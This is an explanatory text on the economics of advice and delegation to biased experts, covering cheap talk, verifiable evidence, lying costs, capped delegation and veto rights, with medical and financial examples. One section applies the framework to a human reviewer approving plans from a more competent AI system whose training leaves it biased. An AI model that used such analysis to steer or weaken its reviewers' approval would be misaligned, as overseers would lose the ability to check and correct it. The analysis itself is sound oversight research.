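# Delegating decisions to better-informed experts whose interests may differ from yours

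## The situation and the terms needed to analyse it

Experts advise on, and often make, decisions whose consequences other people bear. Doctors recommend operations to patients, and brokers recommend funds to savers who could not value the funds themselves. The economic theory of these relationships deals with a person who must make a decision, lacks the knowledge to make it well, and can turn to an expert who has that knowledge but may want something different. The person can ask for advice and then choose. Delegation means letting the expert choose instead, either freely or within limits. An approval right, or veto, is an intermediate arrangement in which the expert draws up a proposal that the person can accept or refuse but cannot rewrite.

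A man newly diagnosed with localized prostate cancer, meaning cancer that has not spread outside the gland, can have the prostate removed, have radiation, or leave the tumour alone while doctors monitor it. Urologists, who perform the operation, often recommend surgery, though they have begun to recommend monitoring more often. Radiation oncologists prefer radiation. *Influence of Men's Personality and Social Support on Treatment Decision-Making* found that men who saw a radiation oncologist as well as a urologist or family doctor were more likely to choose radiation over surgery, even after adjustment for age, race, other illnesses and the risk level of the tumour. That alone does not prove that the doctors' preferences drive the choice, since men who already favour radiation may seek out radiation oncologists. Sommers and colleagues, whose study of 167 patients the same paper cites, thought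 both explanations were probably partly right.

The patient is the principal, the less-informed party whose interests are at stake and who holds the right to decide. The urologist is the expert, the better-informed party who advises, proposes or decides. Her bias, which economists write as b, is the gap between what she wants done and what he would want if he knew everything she knows. This gap counts as bias whatever her motive. She may earn more from operating, or she may care more than he does about removing the tumour and less about the side effects.

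A surgeon has read her patient's biopsy and knows how similar cases turned out. The patient knows neither, but he knows that she knows more than he does. Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, treated this shared awareness as one of the main things that make medicine an unusual market. Buyers of most goods know less than the seller about how a product is made, but can judge about as well what it will do for them. Patients can't judge a treatment's effects as well as a physician can. They also learn little by trial, because people have few severe illnesses and recovery is hard to predict under any treatment. Arrow also observed that society expects a physician's advice to be "completely divorced from self-interest", and interpreted such norms as an attempt to compensate for what the market fails to supply. Most later theory omits this norm and analyses what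 happens when experts follow their own interests.

Laffont and Martimort (2001) explain in *The Theory of Incentives I* that the difficulty arises only when there is both a conflict of aims and private knowledge. If the urologist wanted exactly what the patient wants, the patient could follow her advice, and the only remaining problem would be getting information to the right place. If their aims differed but he could see everything she sees, he could write a contract that made her do exactly what he would have done. When both conditions hold, neither remedy is available. Laffont and Martimort quote Arrow's 1968 remark that, because people choose an agent for specialised knowledge, "the principal can never hope to completely check the agent's performance".

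### Hidden information, hidden effort, and experts who treat what they diagnose

Economists usually call the expert the agent and the person who delegates the principal. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, gave an early formal definition of an agency relationship as one in which one party acts for, on behalf of, or as representative of another in some domain of decisions. This definition is broad, and Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divided agency relationships according to what the principal cannot see.

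Under hidden information, the expert has observed something that the principal has not, so the principal may watch the whole decision and still not know whether it was right. A patient, for example, knows that he has had an operation but not whether he should have had it. Arrow's example was the centrally planned economy, where factory managers know how much their plants can produce and have reason to understate it, because a lower target is easier to meet. The question for the principal is whether the expert will tell the truth, and two kinds of model address it. In models of cheap talk, sending a message does not itself reduce the expert's payoff, and the message cannot be checked and binds nobody. Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the model on which this literature is based in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Models of delegation keep the conflict of interest and the private knowledge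 but let the principal give up some or all of the decision. Deimen and Szalay (2017) compare advice with delegation in a model where the expert also chooses what to find out, and show that asking for advice does better in some problems. Cheap talk models also assume that the expert cannot offer verifiable evidence, so they do not fit a urologist who can hand over a biopsy report that she could withhold but could not forge.

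Hidden effort, where the doubt is whether the expert will do the work, is the most typical case of what Arrow called hidden action. The patient cannot tell whether the urologist studied the scan or glanced at it, even from the result, because the result also depends on luck. Economists analyse this with principal-agent contracts. In Ross's version, the principal sets a fee that depends on the payoff, anticipating that the agent will choose whichever action is best for the agent given that fee. Ross acknowledged that people may hire an agent precisely because the agent is better informed, but assumed for simplicity that both sides hold the same beliefs about the world. The basic contract model is therefore about diligence, and expertise has to be added to it.

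The principal-agent model also fits its best example badly. Arrow thought the relationship between physician and patient matched the model almost perfectly, yet noticed that physicians' fees do not depend on whether the patient recovers. Malpractice liability ties physicians' earnings to outcomes only slightly, and in a limited class of cases. Arrow explained that elaborate contracts are difficult to write and understand, that people often judge performance by criteria nobody could have stated in advance, and that professional ethics and reputation provide some of the motivation that the theory attributes to pay.

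A further difficulty arises when the expert sells both the diagnosis and the remedy. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, define credence goods as goods and services where the seller knows better than the buyer what quality the buyer needs. A driver whose car runs again after a repair cannot tell whether a smaller one would have fixed it. The mechanic may do more than the car needs (overtreatment), do too little (undertreatment), or do a small job and bill for a large one (overcharging). Which of these the customer risks depends on what the customer can observe. If the customer pays only if the car works but never sees the repair, a dishonest mechanic will adjust the motor and charge for a new one, since replacing it would cost more and bring in no more money. If the customer asks to see the old parts, a mechanic who wants the larger fee must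 carry out the unnecessary replacement.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Overtreatment of people who cannot check the advice would produce that gap, but so might differences in health, or a doctor's family being warier of surgery.

The man with prostate cancer faces all of these problems at once. His urologist knows more than he does, does work he can't observe, and would perform the operation she recommends. Economists study the problems separately because a model containing all of them would be very hard to solve, and because the remedies differ. For instance, paying for results may make a surgeon more careful without making her more candid about whether to operate.

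### Equilibrium and the discounting of advice

The urologist's advice depends on how she expects the patient to respond, and his response depends on what he thinks her advice means. Economists analyse this mutual dependence by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. A strategy is a complete plan, which for the expert covers what to say in every case she might meet, and for the principal covers what to do after every message he might hear. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, state a further condition for advice, that after each message the principal's beliefs about the case must follow from the expert's strategy and how likely each case was to begin with.

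Suppose 100 men consult the urologist. Surgery is the better choice for 40 of them, slightly the worse choice for another 30, and plainly a mistake for the remaining 30. The urologist leans towards operating, so she recommends surgery to the first 40 and to the 30 close cases. A man who takes her at her word concludes that surgery is certainly best for him, but one who knows her leaning works out that it is best for only 40 of the 70 men who hear this advice, or 57%. He still agrees to the operation, because it is more likely to be right than wrong. If she had advised against surgery, he could have believed her completely, because that advice goes against her leaning.

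This is an equilibrium, since she gets the operations she wants and he does the best he can with what he has heard. She has not deceived him, because among men who put their chance of being better off with surgery at 57%, 57% are. Her bias still does harm, as thirty men have an operation they would have refused with full information. However shrewd they are, they cannot tell themselves apart from the 40 who are better off with surgery, because both groups hear the same words.

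Now suppose she would prefer to operate on all 100. If patients kept following her recommendation, she would gain by recommending surgery to the last 30 as well. But once everybody gets the same recommendation, the chance that surgery is right for a patient stays at 40%, as it was before she spoke, so a patient who understands this ignores her. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with a job applicant who wants the demanding, better-paid post whatever her ability. The employer learns nothing from her claim to be able. If a less able applicant would be miserable in that post, though, the employer can believe the claim, because a less able applicant would have no reason to lie. Talk is cheap in the sense that it takes no money or effort to produce, but it can still matter a great deal when the listener acts on it.

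Every model of this kind has what economists call a babbling equilibrium, no matter how closely the two sides' interests agree. In it, the listener ignores whatever the speaker says, and the speaker, knowing this, might as well talk at random. Farrell and Rabin regard this equilibrium as absurd when the two sides share a language and a purpose, and most analysis focuses on the equilibrium that conveys the most information.

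Real principals may not discount an expert's advice as much as the theory supposes. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, decision makers partly discounted a recommendation when they knew that the expert gained more from it. Patients may be less guarded. *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making* cites work by Scherr and colleagues on prostate cancer, in which the physician's recommendation influenced the choice of treatment more than the patient's own preference did. The patients may have been sensibly deferring to the physician's knowledge or failing to discount the advice, and the comparison doesn't show which. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory suggests they should.

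### The standard numerical example

Much of the theory uses one simple example, which Krishna and Morgan call the uniform-quadratic case. The right decision depends on an unknown number, the state, written θ. It lies between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. In the medical case θ might stand for how aggressive the treatment ought to be, with 0 for watching and 1 for the most drastic option. The expert observes θ exactly. The principal knows only the range. Somebody then chooses an action y, which can be any number, and each party suffers a loss equal to the square of the distance between y and the action that party wanted:

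- principal's loss = (y − θ)²
- expert's loss = (y − (θ + b))²

The principal wants the action to equal the state, and the expert wants it to equal the state plus b. If b is 0.1 and the state is 0.4, the principal's ideal action is 0.4 and the expert's is 0.5. Each side's loss is the square of the miss, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1. The value of b is the same in every state, and both sides know it. That is a strong assumption, since a patient can rarely tell how large his surgeon's bias is.

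With squared losses, the principal's best action is the average of the states he still thinks possible. If he knows nothing about the state, he chooses ½, and his expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If he learns that the state lies in an interval of width w, he chooses the midpoint, and his expected loss is w²/12. Learning which half of the range contains the state therefore cuts his expected loss by three quarters, to 1/48, or about 0.021. An arrangement with the expert is useful to him only if it brings his expected loss below 1/12.

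The example also shows why the principal cannot correct for bias by subtracting it. Let the state be 0.4 and b be 0.1 again. If he chooses whatever number she reports, she says 0.5 and gets her way. If he learns to subtract 0.1, she says 0.6, and if he subtracts 0.2, she says 0.7. No fixed discount makes precise reports believable. Farrell and Rabin point out that she may still be able to tell him something, because this argument assumes that her messages must have precise meanings. If he recognises only a few broad claims, such as "low" and "high", even the smallest exaggeration available to her may overshoot what she wants, and she may prefer to be honest.

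### The question about AI

The same structure appears when an AI system draws up a plan and a person has to approve or reject it. The AI system is the expert, and the person is a reviewer, meaning a principal whose task is to accept or refuse an expert's plan. The system's bias is the gap between the plan its training leads it to favour and the plan the reviewer would choose with the same knowledge. Suppose the system is far more competent than the reviewer. The reviewer can read the plan but cannot fully judge the plan's effects, and may be unable to tell afterwards whether another plan would have been better. The question is how much the right to refuse a plan protects such a reviewer.

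## Cheap-talk theory of a single biased expert

Crawford and Sobel studied cheap talk between a principal and one expert whose bias he knows. They found that the expert tells him only which of a few intervals the state lies in, and that he learns less as her bias grows. The derivation is short in the standard example, where the principal wants an action equal to the state θ and the expert wants θ + b.

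### Why the expert reports only an interval

Suppose the expert's messages let the principal work out the state θ exactly. He would then choose θ, and in state 0 the expert would lose b². Ottaviani (2000) points out in *The Economics of Advice* that she could instead send the message for state b and get exactly what she wants. She therefore cannot reveal every state in equilibrium, however the messages are worded.

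The argument needs states that lie close together. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, considers only four possible states, 0, ¼, ½ and ¾. If the expert's bias b is 3/16, she will not always be honest, because in state 0 claiming "¼" puts the action 1/16 away from what she wants, while the truth leaves it 3/16 away. If b is below 1/8, she is honest, because even the smallest lie would leave the action further from what she wants than the truth would.

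With a continuous range of states, between any two actions that the principal sometimes chooses in equilibrium, the expert prefers the one closer to her ideal action, θ + b. Her ideal action rises with the state, so she prefers the lower action below a single switching point and the higher one above it. This is true of every pair of actions, so the states that lead to any one action form an interval. Her message tells the principal only which interval the state is in.

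The number of intervals is finite because the actions for neighboring intervals are at least 2b apart. At the switching point between two intervals, the action the expert wants is b above the state and halfway between the two actions. The principal takes the lower action only for states below the switching point, so that action is at least b below what she wants there. The higher action must then be at least b above it. Wolitzky proves a similar limit for a much wider class of preferences, in which both sides want a higher action in a higher state and the expert always wants an action higher than the principal does by at least some minimum amount.

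Crawford and Sobel also showed that whenever an equilibrium with N intervals exists, there is also one for every smaller number of intervals. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and gave a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

### Where the boundaries fall

In the standard example, the principal responds to each message by choosing the midpoint of its interval. An expert who observes a state exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between their messages. If she preferred the higher message, she would also prefer it at slightly lower states, and would send it there instead of the lower message.

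Let the interval below the boundary have length w and the interval above it length w′. The expert on the boundary wants an action b above it. The lower midpoint is w/2 below the boundary, so it misses what she wants by w/2 + b. The upper midpoint is w′/2 above the boundary and misses by w′/2 − b. Indifference requires the two misses to be equal:

- w/2 + b = w′/2 − b, and therefore w′ = w + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one before, so higher messages are vaguer. They have to be, because the expert wants higher actions than the principal does. If the intervals were all the same length, an expert who saw a state slightly below a boundary would rather claim it was above. Only a vaguer high message removes this temptation, because it leads the principal to choose an action further from the one that expert wants.

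If the shortest interval has length w, the N lengths are w, w + 4b, w + 8b and so on, and they must add up to 1:

- Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since w must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. The state falls in an interval of length ℓ with probability ℓ, and the principal's expected loss is then ℓ²/12, so each interval contributes ℓ³/12. Adding up the contributions gives

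- principal's expected loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

where 1/(12N²) is what he would lose with N equal intervals, and b²(N² − 1)/3 is the extra loss from their unequal lengths.

### A worked case

Let b be 0.05. At most three intervals are possible, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6 is less than 1, while 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2 is not. The shortest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133, and the others are 0.2 and 0.4 longer. The boundaries are therefore near 0.133 and 0.467, and the principal takes actions near 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. His expected loss is about 0.0159, compared with 0.0833 without advice.

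In the medical case, the urologist sends one of three messages, which roughly mean treat "barely", "moderately" or "aggressively". A patient whose state is 0.5 hears "aggressively" and gets a treatment level of 0.733, though the patient would want 0.5 and the urologist 0.55. About four-fifths of the patient's expected loss comes from the top interval of states, where the urologist says "aggressively".

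The expert gains nothing on average from her bias, because the principal's response to each message is right on average. His average action is therefore ½ whether she speaks or not. Her expected loss is about 0.0184, which is his expected loss plus b². If she could commit to telling the exact truth, she would lose only b², or 0.0025.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | End of the lowest interval | Principal's expected loss | Share of the no-advice loss removed |
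|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.0033 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 | 0.0159 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.0308 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.0608 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 | 0% |

For small biases the loss is close to b/3, so halving the bias roughly halves the loss. Two intervals are possible only when b is below 0.25, and from that point on the expert can convey nothing. To see why, suppose she could convince him that the state is 0, so that he would choose 0, and that any other message led him to choose about ½. If b is 0.25 and the state is 0, she wants 0.25, which is equally far from both actions. With any larger bias, or in any higher state, she prefers ½, so she has no reason to send the low message, even though both still agree that higher states call for higher actions. When b is a little above 0.25, letting her decide can still be better than ignoring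 her, which is one reason economists study delegation separately.

### Which equilibrium to expect

With b at 0.05, there are two other equilibria besides the one with three intervals. The principal's expected loss is about 0.0233 in the two-interval equilibrium and 0.0833 in the babbling equilibrium. Before the expert learns the state, both sides prefer three intervals, and Crawford and Sobel used this to justify focusing on the most informative equilibrium.

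Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not find that justification compelling, because an expert who has seen the state may prefer a different equilibrium. If the state is 0.45, she wants 0.5, which a principal who ignores her will choose, but in the three-interval equilibrium she gets 0.3. The usual methods for ruling out implausible equilibria don't help either. They restrict what a listener may infer from a message that nobody was expected to send, but when messages are free, every message can already be in use.

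Chen and colleagues propose a different test. An equilibrium passes if an expert who sees the lowest possible state would not want to prove it, even if she could. In the example, she wants a decision of 0.05, and proof would get her 0. Babbling gives her 0.5 and two intervals give her 0.2, both further from what she wants, so she would rather offer the proof. Three intervals give her 0.067, which is closer to what she wants than 0 is. In the standard example, only the most informative equilibrium passes, whatever the bias.

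They support the test by adding a small chance that the expert always tells the truth and the principal always believes her, or a small cost of lying, and then letting it shrink to zero. The equilibria that remain pass the test, provided that experts with higher states never send lower messages (and, with lying costs, that principals never respond to higher messages with lower actions). Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, reach a single informative outcome under a similar restriction by letting each side repeatedly adjust to the other's behaviour. The restriction is natural where words have ordinary meanings, but the results depend heavily on it. Without it, Chen and colleagues note, every equilibrium can survive in a version with finitely many states and messages. The losses in the table are therefore best read as the least a principal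 can expect to lose, since the basic model allows the expert and principal to fail to communicate at all.

### Evidence the expert can withhold but not fake

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller of boxes of apples who may say as little as he likes but may not lie. Buyers know that a box can hold from 0 to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If he says "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. He cannot gain by being silent or vague, so he discloses the true number.

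When experts can prove what they know, their information comes out through a process economists call unravelling. In the standard example, an expert who observes state 1 proves it, because proof leads to a higher action than any vague message would. The expert with the highest remaining state then has the same reason to offer proof, and so on down to 0. The principal therefore learns the state exactly, even when the bias is far above 0.25.

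Chen and colleagues show that unravelling occurs when an upward-biased expert can prove that the state is no lower than she claims. If she can prove only that it is no higher, the evidence rules out the less informative equilibria in the standard example but doesn't improve the best one, because she still can't prove that she isn't overstating. For example, if a urologist who leans towards surgery can prove that a tumour is serious, her patient can take a missing biopsy report as a sign that it is mild.

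Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman with several facts about a product. His buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, whereas a patient who does not know that a test took place cannot conclude anything from not hearing about it. Milgrom also shows that the result weakens when the buyer can take in only some of the facts. If there are twenty and he can absorb three, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the three most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that the other seventeen are no better than the weakest of the three, so he is not deceived, but he knows much less than the salesman.

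Grossman limits his result to statements that are easy to communicate and check. A doctor could explain a contribution to the study of ulcers, but the patient might need four years of medical school to follow it. "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is easy to understand, but nobody can verify it. If a principal can't follow an expert's evidence, it is little better than cheap talk.

### Lies that cost something

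Many statements can be faked, but there are deterrents. An auditor may catch a false report, a manager may have to spend time altering the accounts, and some people dislike lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a penalty that rises at an increasing rate with the size of the lie.

When lying itself lowers an expert's payoff, nearly every expert still exaggerates, and the principal allows for it. An expert who told the truth would do badly, because the principal would assume she was exaggerating and infer a state lower than the real one. This correction fails in cheap talk, because the expert can respond by exaggerating more. Here each further exaggeration lowers her payoff by more than the last, so she eventually stops. When the state is low, the principal can then infer it from her claim. He can't fully distinguish high states, because there is a highest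 possible claim and many experts who observe high states make the same claim.

As lying becomes very costly, reports approach the exact truth. As the cost falls towards zero, experts who observe very different states make the same extreme claims. When the conflict of interest is large, the model's outcomes therefore range from babbling to full disclosure, depending on the cost of lying. In his leading example, Kartik also finds that asking for advice can beat delegation however large the conflict, provided lying costs are not too small. The experts bear these costs even though their lies do not systematically deceive the principal.

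### Listeners who take advice at face value

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the principal understands the expert's incentives perfectly. Ottaviani, writing about financial advice, assumes that some investors are naive and do whatever the adviser recommends. The adviser cannot tell which investors are naive. If a fraction p are sophisticated, there is an equilibrium in which she reports θ + b/(1 − p).

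If b is 0.05 and half the investors are naive, she overstates every state by 0.1. A sophisticated investor subtracts 0.1 and learns the state exactly. His action is 0.05 below what she wants, while a naive investor's is 0.05 above it. She doesn't exaggerate more because a higher report would move the sophisticated investor's action closer to what she wants but the naive investor's further away. Naive investors therefore deter her from exaggerating further, and sophisticated investors benefit from their presence.

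Naive investors lose more when more of the other investors are sophisticated. When half the investors are naive, each naive investor loses 0.01. When only a tenth are, the adviser overstates by 0.5 and each naive investor loses 0.25, three times what he would lose by ignoring her. The average loss across all investors is 0.005 when half are naive and 0.025 when a tenth are, compared with 0.0159 when all are sophisticated. When all are naive, the loss is only 0.0025, because following the advice exactly amounts to delegating the decision to the adviser and uses all of her knowledge.

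These figures assume that the adviser can report numbers above 1. If the scale has a top, reports bunch there, as they do with other lying costs, and sophisticated investors no longer learn every state. Ottaviani also concludes that a commission that biases the adviser raises the average amount invested only if some investors are naive. In that case, firms that sell financial products have a reason to pay it.

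### Decisions that are not a single number

An expert who wants the same thing in every state can convey nothing about a single yes-or-no choice, but she may still be useful when there is more than one thing to compare. Wolitzky gives an example from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and cares only about selling one of them, no matter which. The buyer's values for each good and for buying nothing are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The seller truthfully names the better good, since she has no reason to favour the other. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and benefits both sides. Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, because a seller with even a slight private reason to prefer one sale over another might act on it instead of naming the better good.

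Aybas and Callander's *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (2024) studies decisions with many possible actions and much uncertainty. It identifies an equilibrium in which the principal keeps the right to decide, but the outcome is exactly what the expert would have chosen with full authority. In Crawford and Sobel's simpler setting, the outcome loses information but favours the principal.

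## Theory of delegation, limits and approval rights

When the expert's bias is 0.05 in the standard example, the principal's expected loss is about 0.0159 if he acts on the best advice she will give. If he lets her decide instead, she always takes an action 0.05 above the state, and he loses 0.05² = 0.0025, less than a sixth as much. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that delegating also beats asking for advice in much more general settings, as long as the bias isn't too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

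An expert who only advises will report no more than an interval, so some of her information is lost. An expert who decides uses everything she knows, and the principal loses only from her bias, b. In the standard example, the principal's loss from delegation is b². If the expert instead advises and her messages distinguish N intervals, the unequal lengths of those intervals alone create a loss of b²(N² − 1)/3, which is at least b² when N is 2 or more. Delegation is therefore better for the principal whenever advice would convey any information.

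Once the bias b reaches 0.25, advice conveys no information, and the principal must choose between delegating, with an expected loss of b², and deciding alone, with an expected loss of 1/12. Delegation gives the smaller loss until b reaches about 0.289, which is the standard deviation of the state. If the range of possible states were twice as wide, he would delegate to an expert with up to twice the bias. A patient who has no idea whether his treatment should be mild or drastic therefore has more reason to leave the choice to a biased urologist than a patient who already has a fair idea.

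### Limits on what the expert may choose

The principal can do better than full delegation by forbidding the highest actions. Suppose he lets the expert take any action up to a cap c. In states below c − b she takes her ideal action, and the cap makes no difference. In all higher states she takes c. He should therefore set c as he would set any single action for that group of states, at their average. They run from c − b to 1, so

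- c = (c − b + 1)/2, and therefore c = 1 − b

If b is 0.05, the cap is 0.95 and it binds in states above 0.90. The capped action is too high in half of those states and too low in the other half, and the average squared error across them falls from b² to b²/3. These states span an interval of width 2b, so the cap lowers the expected loss by 4b³/3, from b² (0.0025) to b² − 4b³/3 (about 0.0023).

| Bias b | Loss with best advice | Loss with full delegation | Loss with a cap at 1 − b |
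|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

The cap hardly matters when the bias is small. At a bias of 0.3, an uncapped expert is worse than no expert, but a cap lets her remove a third of the loss from deciding without her. Delegating with a cap stops helping only when the bias reaches 0.5, because the cap is then ½, the action the principal would choose alone.

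Holmström introduced this problem in 1977 and proved that, in the standard example, no other set of permitted actions does better than an interval. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces how later work extended the result and gives a more general form of the rule for the cap, which should be the action the principal would choose knowing only that the state is high enough for the cap to bind. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) describes the best set of permitted actions for a much wider range of preferences and finds that it is an interval when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. If the expert's bias changes sharply with the state, the principal may instead do best to offer her just two actions.

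To see why gaps usually hurt, suppose the principal allows every action up to the cap except those between 0.4 and 0.6. An expert who wants 0.45 takes 0.4, and one who wants 0.55 takes 0.6. The ban leaves her average action unchanged, so it doesn't reduce her bias, but it spreads her actions further from what either side wants. In the standard example, a gap of length g adds g³/12 to the principal's expected loss.

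All of this assumes that the principal keeps his word and lets the expert's choice stand. When the expert takes the action 0.5, the principal can work out that the state is 0.45 and would like to lower the action to match. If she expected him to do that, she would have asked for a higher action, and her choice would be only cheap talk.

### Formal and real authority

A principal can also keep the right to decide but rarely use it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal and an expert can each put effort into learning the payoffs of several projects. If the principal learns them, he picks his own favourite, whatever the expert proposes. If he doesn't, he approves her proposal, because her favourite is worth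 something to him on average, while a project he picked blindly might be disastrous. The expert then has real authority without formal authority. This happens more often when the principal has less time for each decision.

One advantage of approving without checking is that the expert works harder when she expects to get her way. Suppose the principal learns about the projects half the time, and his favourite is worth half as much to her as her own. Learning about the projects herself then raises her expected payoff by half the value of her favourite if he can overrule her, and by three-quarters if he can't. When the principal gives up formal authority, she therefore investigates more and he investigates less. Aghion and Tirole conclude that he should keep the decisions he already knows a great deal about, since her initiative matters least there.

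The principal's right to overrule an expert can also make the expert secretive. She may know something that would make his own investigation easier, and if their aims differ enough, she will withhold it to keep him dependent on her. She has no such reason to withhold it if nobody can overrule her.

Aghion and Tirole assume that the expert's favourite project is never worse for the principal than doing nothing, so an uninformed principal approves whatever she proposes. If some projects she might propose would lose him money, he can refuse to approve any proposal until she proves that it is not one of them. She can do this only with verifiable evidence, so formal authority is more useful to an uninformed principal when the expert has such evidence.

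Deimen and Szalay (2018), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, describe a case in which the principal should keep the decision even though he cannot investigate at all. The principal and the expert agree on the status quo but may disagree about how to respond to news. The expert chooses how precisely to study which action is best for the principal and which is best for her. If she will also make the decision, she learns what is best for her and does it. If she must instead persuade the principal, he may give little weight to advice based on that research, especially if extreme disagreement is likely. She then does better to learn exactly what is best for him and stay partly ignorant of what is best for her. He can follow the resulting advice, which serves him better than delegation would.

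In Deimen and Szalay's model, the principal has to see what the expert is studying, though not what she finds. Their example is an in-house consultant whose requests for files are easy to monitor. If she could do her research in secret, she would go back to studying her own interests and her advice would lose its value. Their model also leaves out the cost of research. Ball and Gao include it in a model where the principal delegates, and find that he may want to forbid the action the expert would take if she had learned nothing. The ban hurts him when she is well informed, but it gives her a reason to become informed. For some costs of research, he prefers a slightly biased expert to an unbiased one, because the action he must forbid is then no longer his own favourite.

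### What a right to refuse does to proposals

The value of an approval right depends on the default, meaning what happens if the principal refuses. Approval rights are common. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, mentions managers who need approval for an investment, and school districts in Oregon and New York that must put their spending proposals to the voters. Although the principal never has to use a veto, Dessein found that keeping one typically leaves the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

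The harm comes from proposals close to the default. Suppose the bias is 0.05 and the default is 0.5. If the expert always proposed her ideal action, the principal would infer from a proposal of 0.53 that the state was 0.48. He would prefer the default, so he would refuse. He would refuse every other proposal between 0.5 and 0.6 for the same reason. An expert who knows this will ask for more than she wants, which makes him suspicious of proposals a little above 0.6 as well.

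In one equilibrium, the smallest increase he approves is to 0.7. She proposes it in states between 0.55 and 0.65, and he is just willing to accept it because the average of those states is 0.6, halfway between the proposal and the default. In states between 0.45 and 0.55, the default stays in place. In all other states, she gets her ideal action. The veto in effect rules out actions between 0.5 and 0.7, which raises his expected loss from 0.0025 to about 0.0032. This is still only a fifth of what he would lose by taking advice and deciding for himself.

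He cannot escape the harm by resolving never to use the veto, because the expert knows before she proposes that refusing a proposal of 0.53 would be in his interest.

Mylovanov's *Veto-Based Delegation* (2004) restates Dessein's result with an exact threshold when all states are equally likely. If the default is d, full delegation is better than the veto whenever the expert's bias b is at most (1 − d)/3. Above that, the veto is better if the principal is not too averse to risk. When a refusal leaves the action at 0, as when a patient declines all treatment, the threshold is ⅓. In the standard example the principal would stop delegating at 0.289 anyway, so it is fair to call the bias at which such a veto becomes better than delegation "extreme".

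Marino reached the opposite conclusion. In his model the expert proposes the size of an investment, and the principal can do better with a veto than by delegating, at any bias for which the comparison makes sense. This happens if the veto deters the expert from proposing low-quality projects that she would carry out under delegation, and if such projects are likely enough.

Mylovanov attributes the disagreement to the default, which he lets the principal choose and Dessein treats as given. The best default in the standard example is 1 − b, the same as the optimal cap. If b is 0.05, a refusal then leads to the action 0.95. The expert proposes her ideal action whenever it is below 0.95, and the principal accepts because the proposal is already higher than he would like and the default is higher still. He refuses any proposal above 0.95. Nobody makes such a proposal in equilibrium, so he can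 believe that the state behind it would be 0.95, in which case the default is exactly what he wants. The outcome is the same as with a cap, including his expected loss of 0.0023.

Mylovanov proves that a veto with a well-chosen default can achieve any outcome the principal could reach by limiting the expert's choices, provided that she does not lean upwards in low states and downwards in high ones. A veto is also simpler to set up, because the principal specifies one default instead of every permitted action. But the default has to be extreme, and it becomes more extreme as the bias shrinks. A patient would have to arrange to receive nearly the most drastic treatment available if he refused his urologist's plan. In practice, refusals more often leave things as they were, and then Dessein's conclusion is the better guide. Approval games also tend to have several equilibria, so a well-chosen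 default makes the good outcome possible but does not guarantee it.

If the principal could replace a rejected proposal with any action he liked, the arrangement would be cheap talk. Mylovanov shows that to get the outcome of the optimal cap, the principal must give up the power to impose any action he wants the expert to propose, except the highest.

In these models the expert wants a higher action in a higher state. Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, instead consider an expert whose preferences do not depend on the state. They find that a form of veto is the best arrangement if the principal is more averse than the expert to the risk of leaving the status quo.

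### A reviewer who can only accept or reject

Many approval decisions have only two options. A bank grants a mortgage or turns it down, and a journal publishes a paper or rejects it. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) analyses this case for a project that is either good or bad. Rejecting the project gives both sides 0, and accepting a bad one gives both the same loss. Accepting a good one gives the expert b more than it gives the reviewer, so bias here is an extra reward for success.

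Suppose success is worth 1 to the reviewer, failure is worth −2, and 40% of projects are good. Without advice he rejects every project, because accepting one would lose him 0.8 on average. He needs a success probability of at least ⅔ to break even. The expert sees a score s between 0 and 1, which tends to be higher for good projects. Garfagnini and colleagues often use scores with linear densities, 2s for good projects and 2(1 − s) for bad ones. If good and bad projects were equally common, a project with score s would succeed with probability s. With 40% good projects, the odds of success are ⅔ × s/(1 − s).

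An expert who gets 1 + b from a success and loses 2 from a failure wants to accept when those odds are at least 2/(1 + b). This gives her a cutoff, t, and the reviewer's expected gain if he follows her recommendations:

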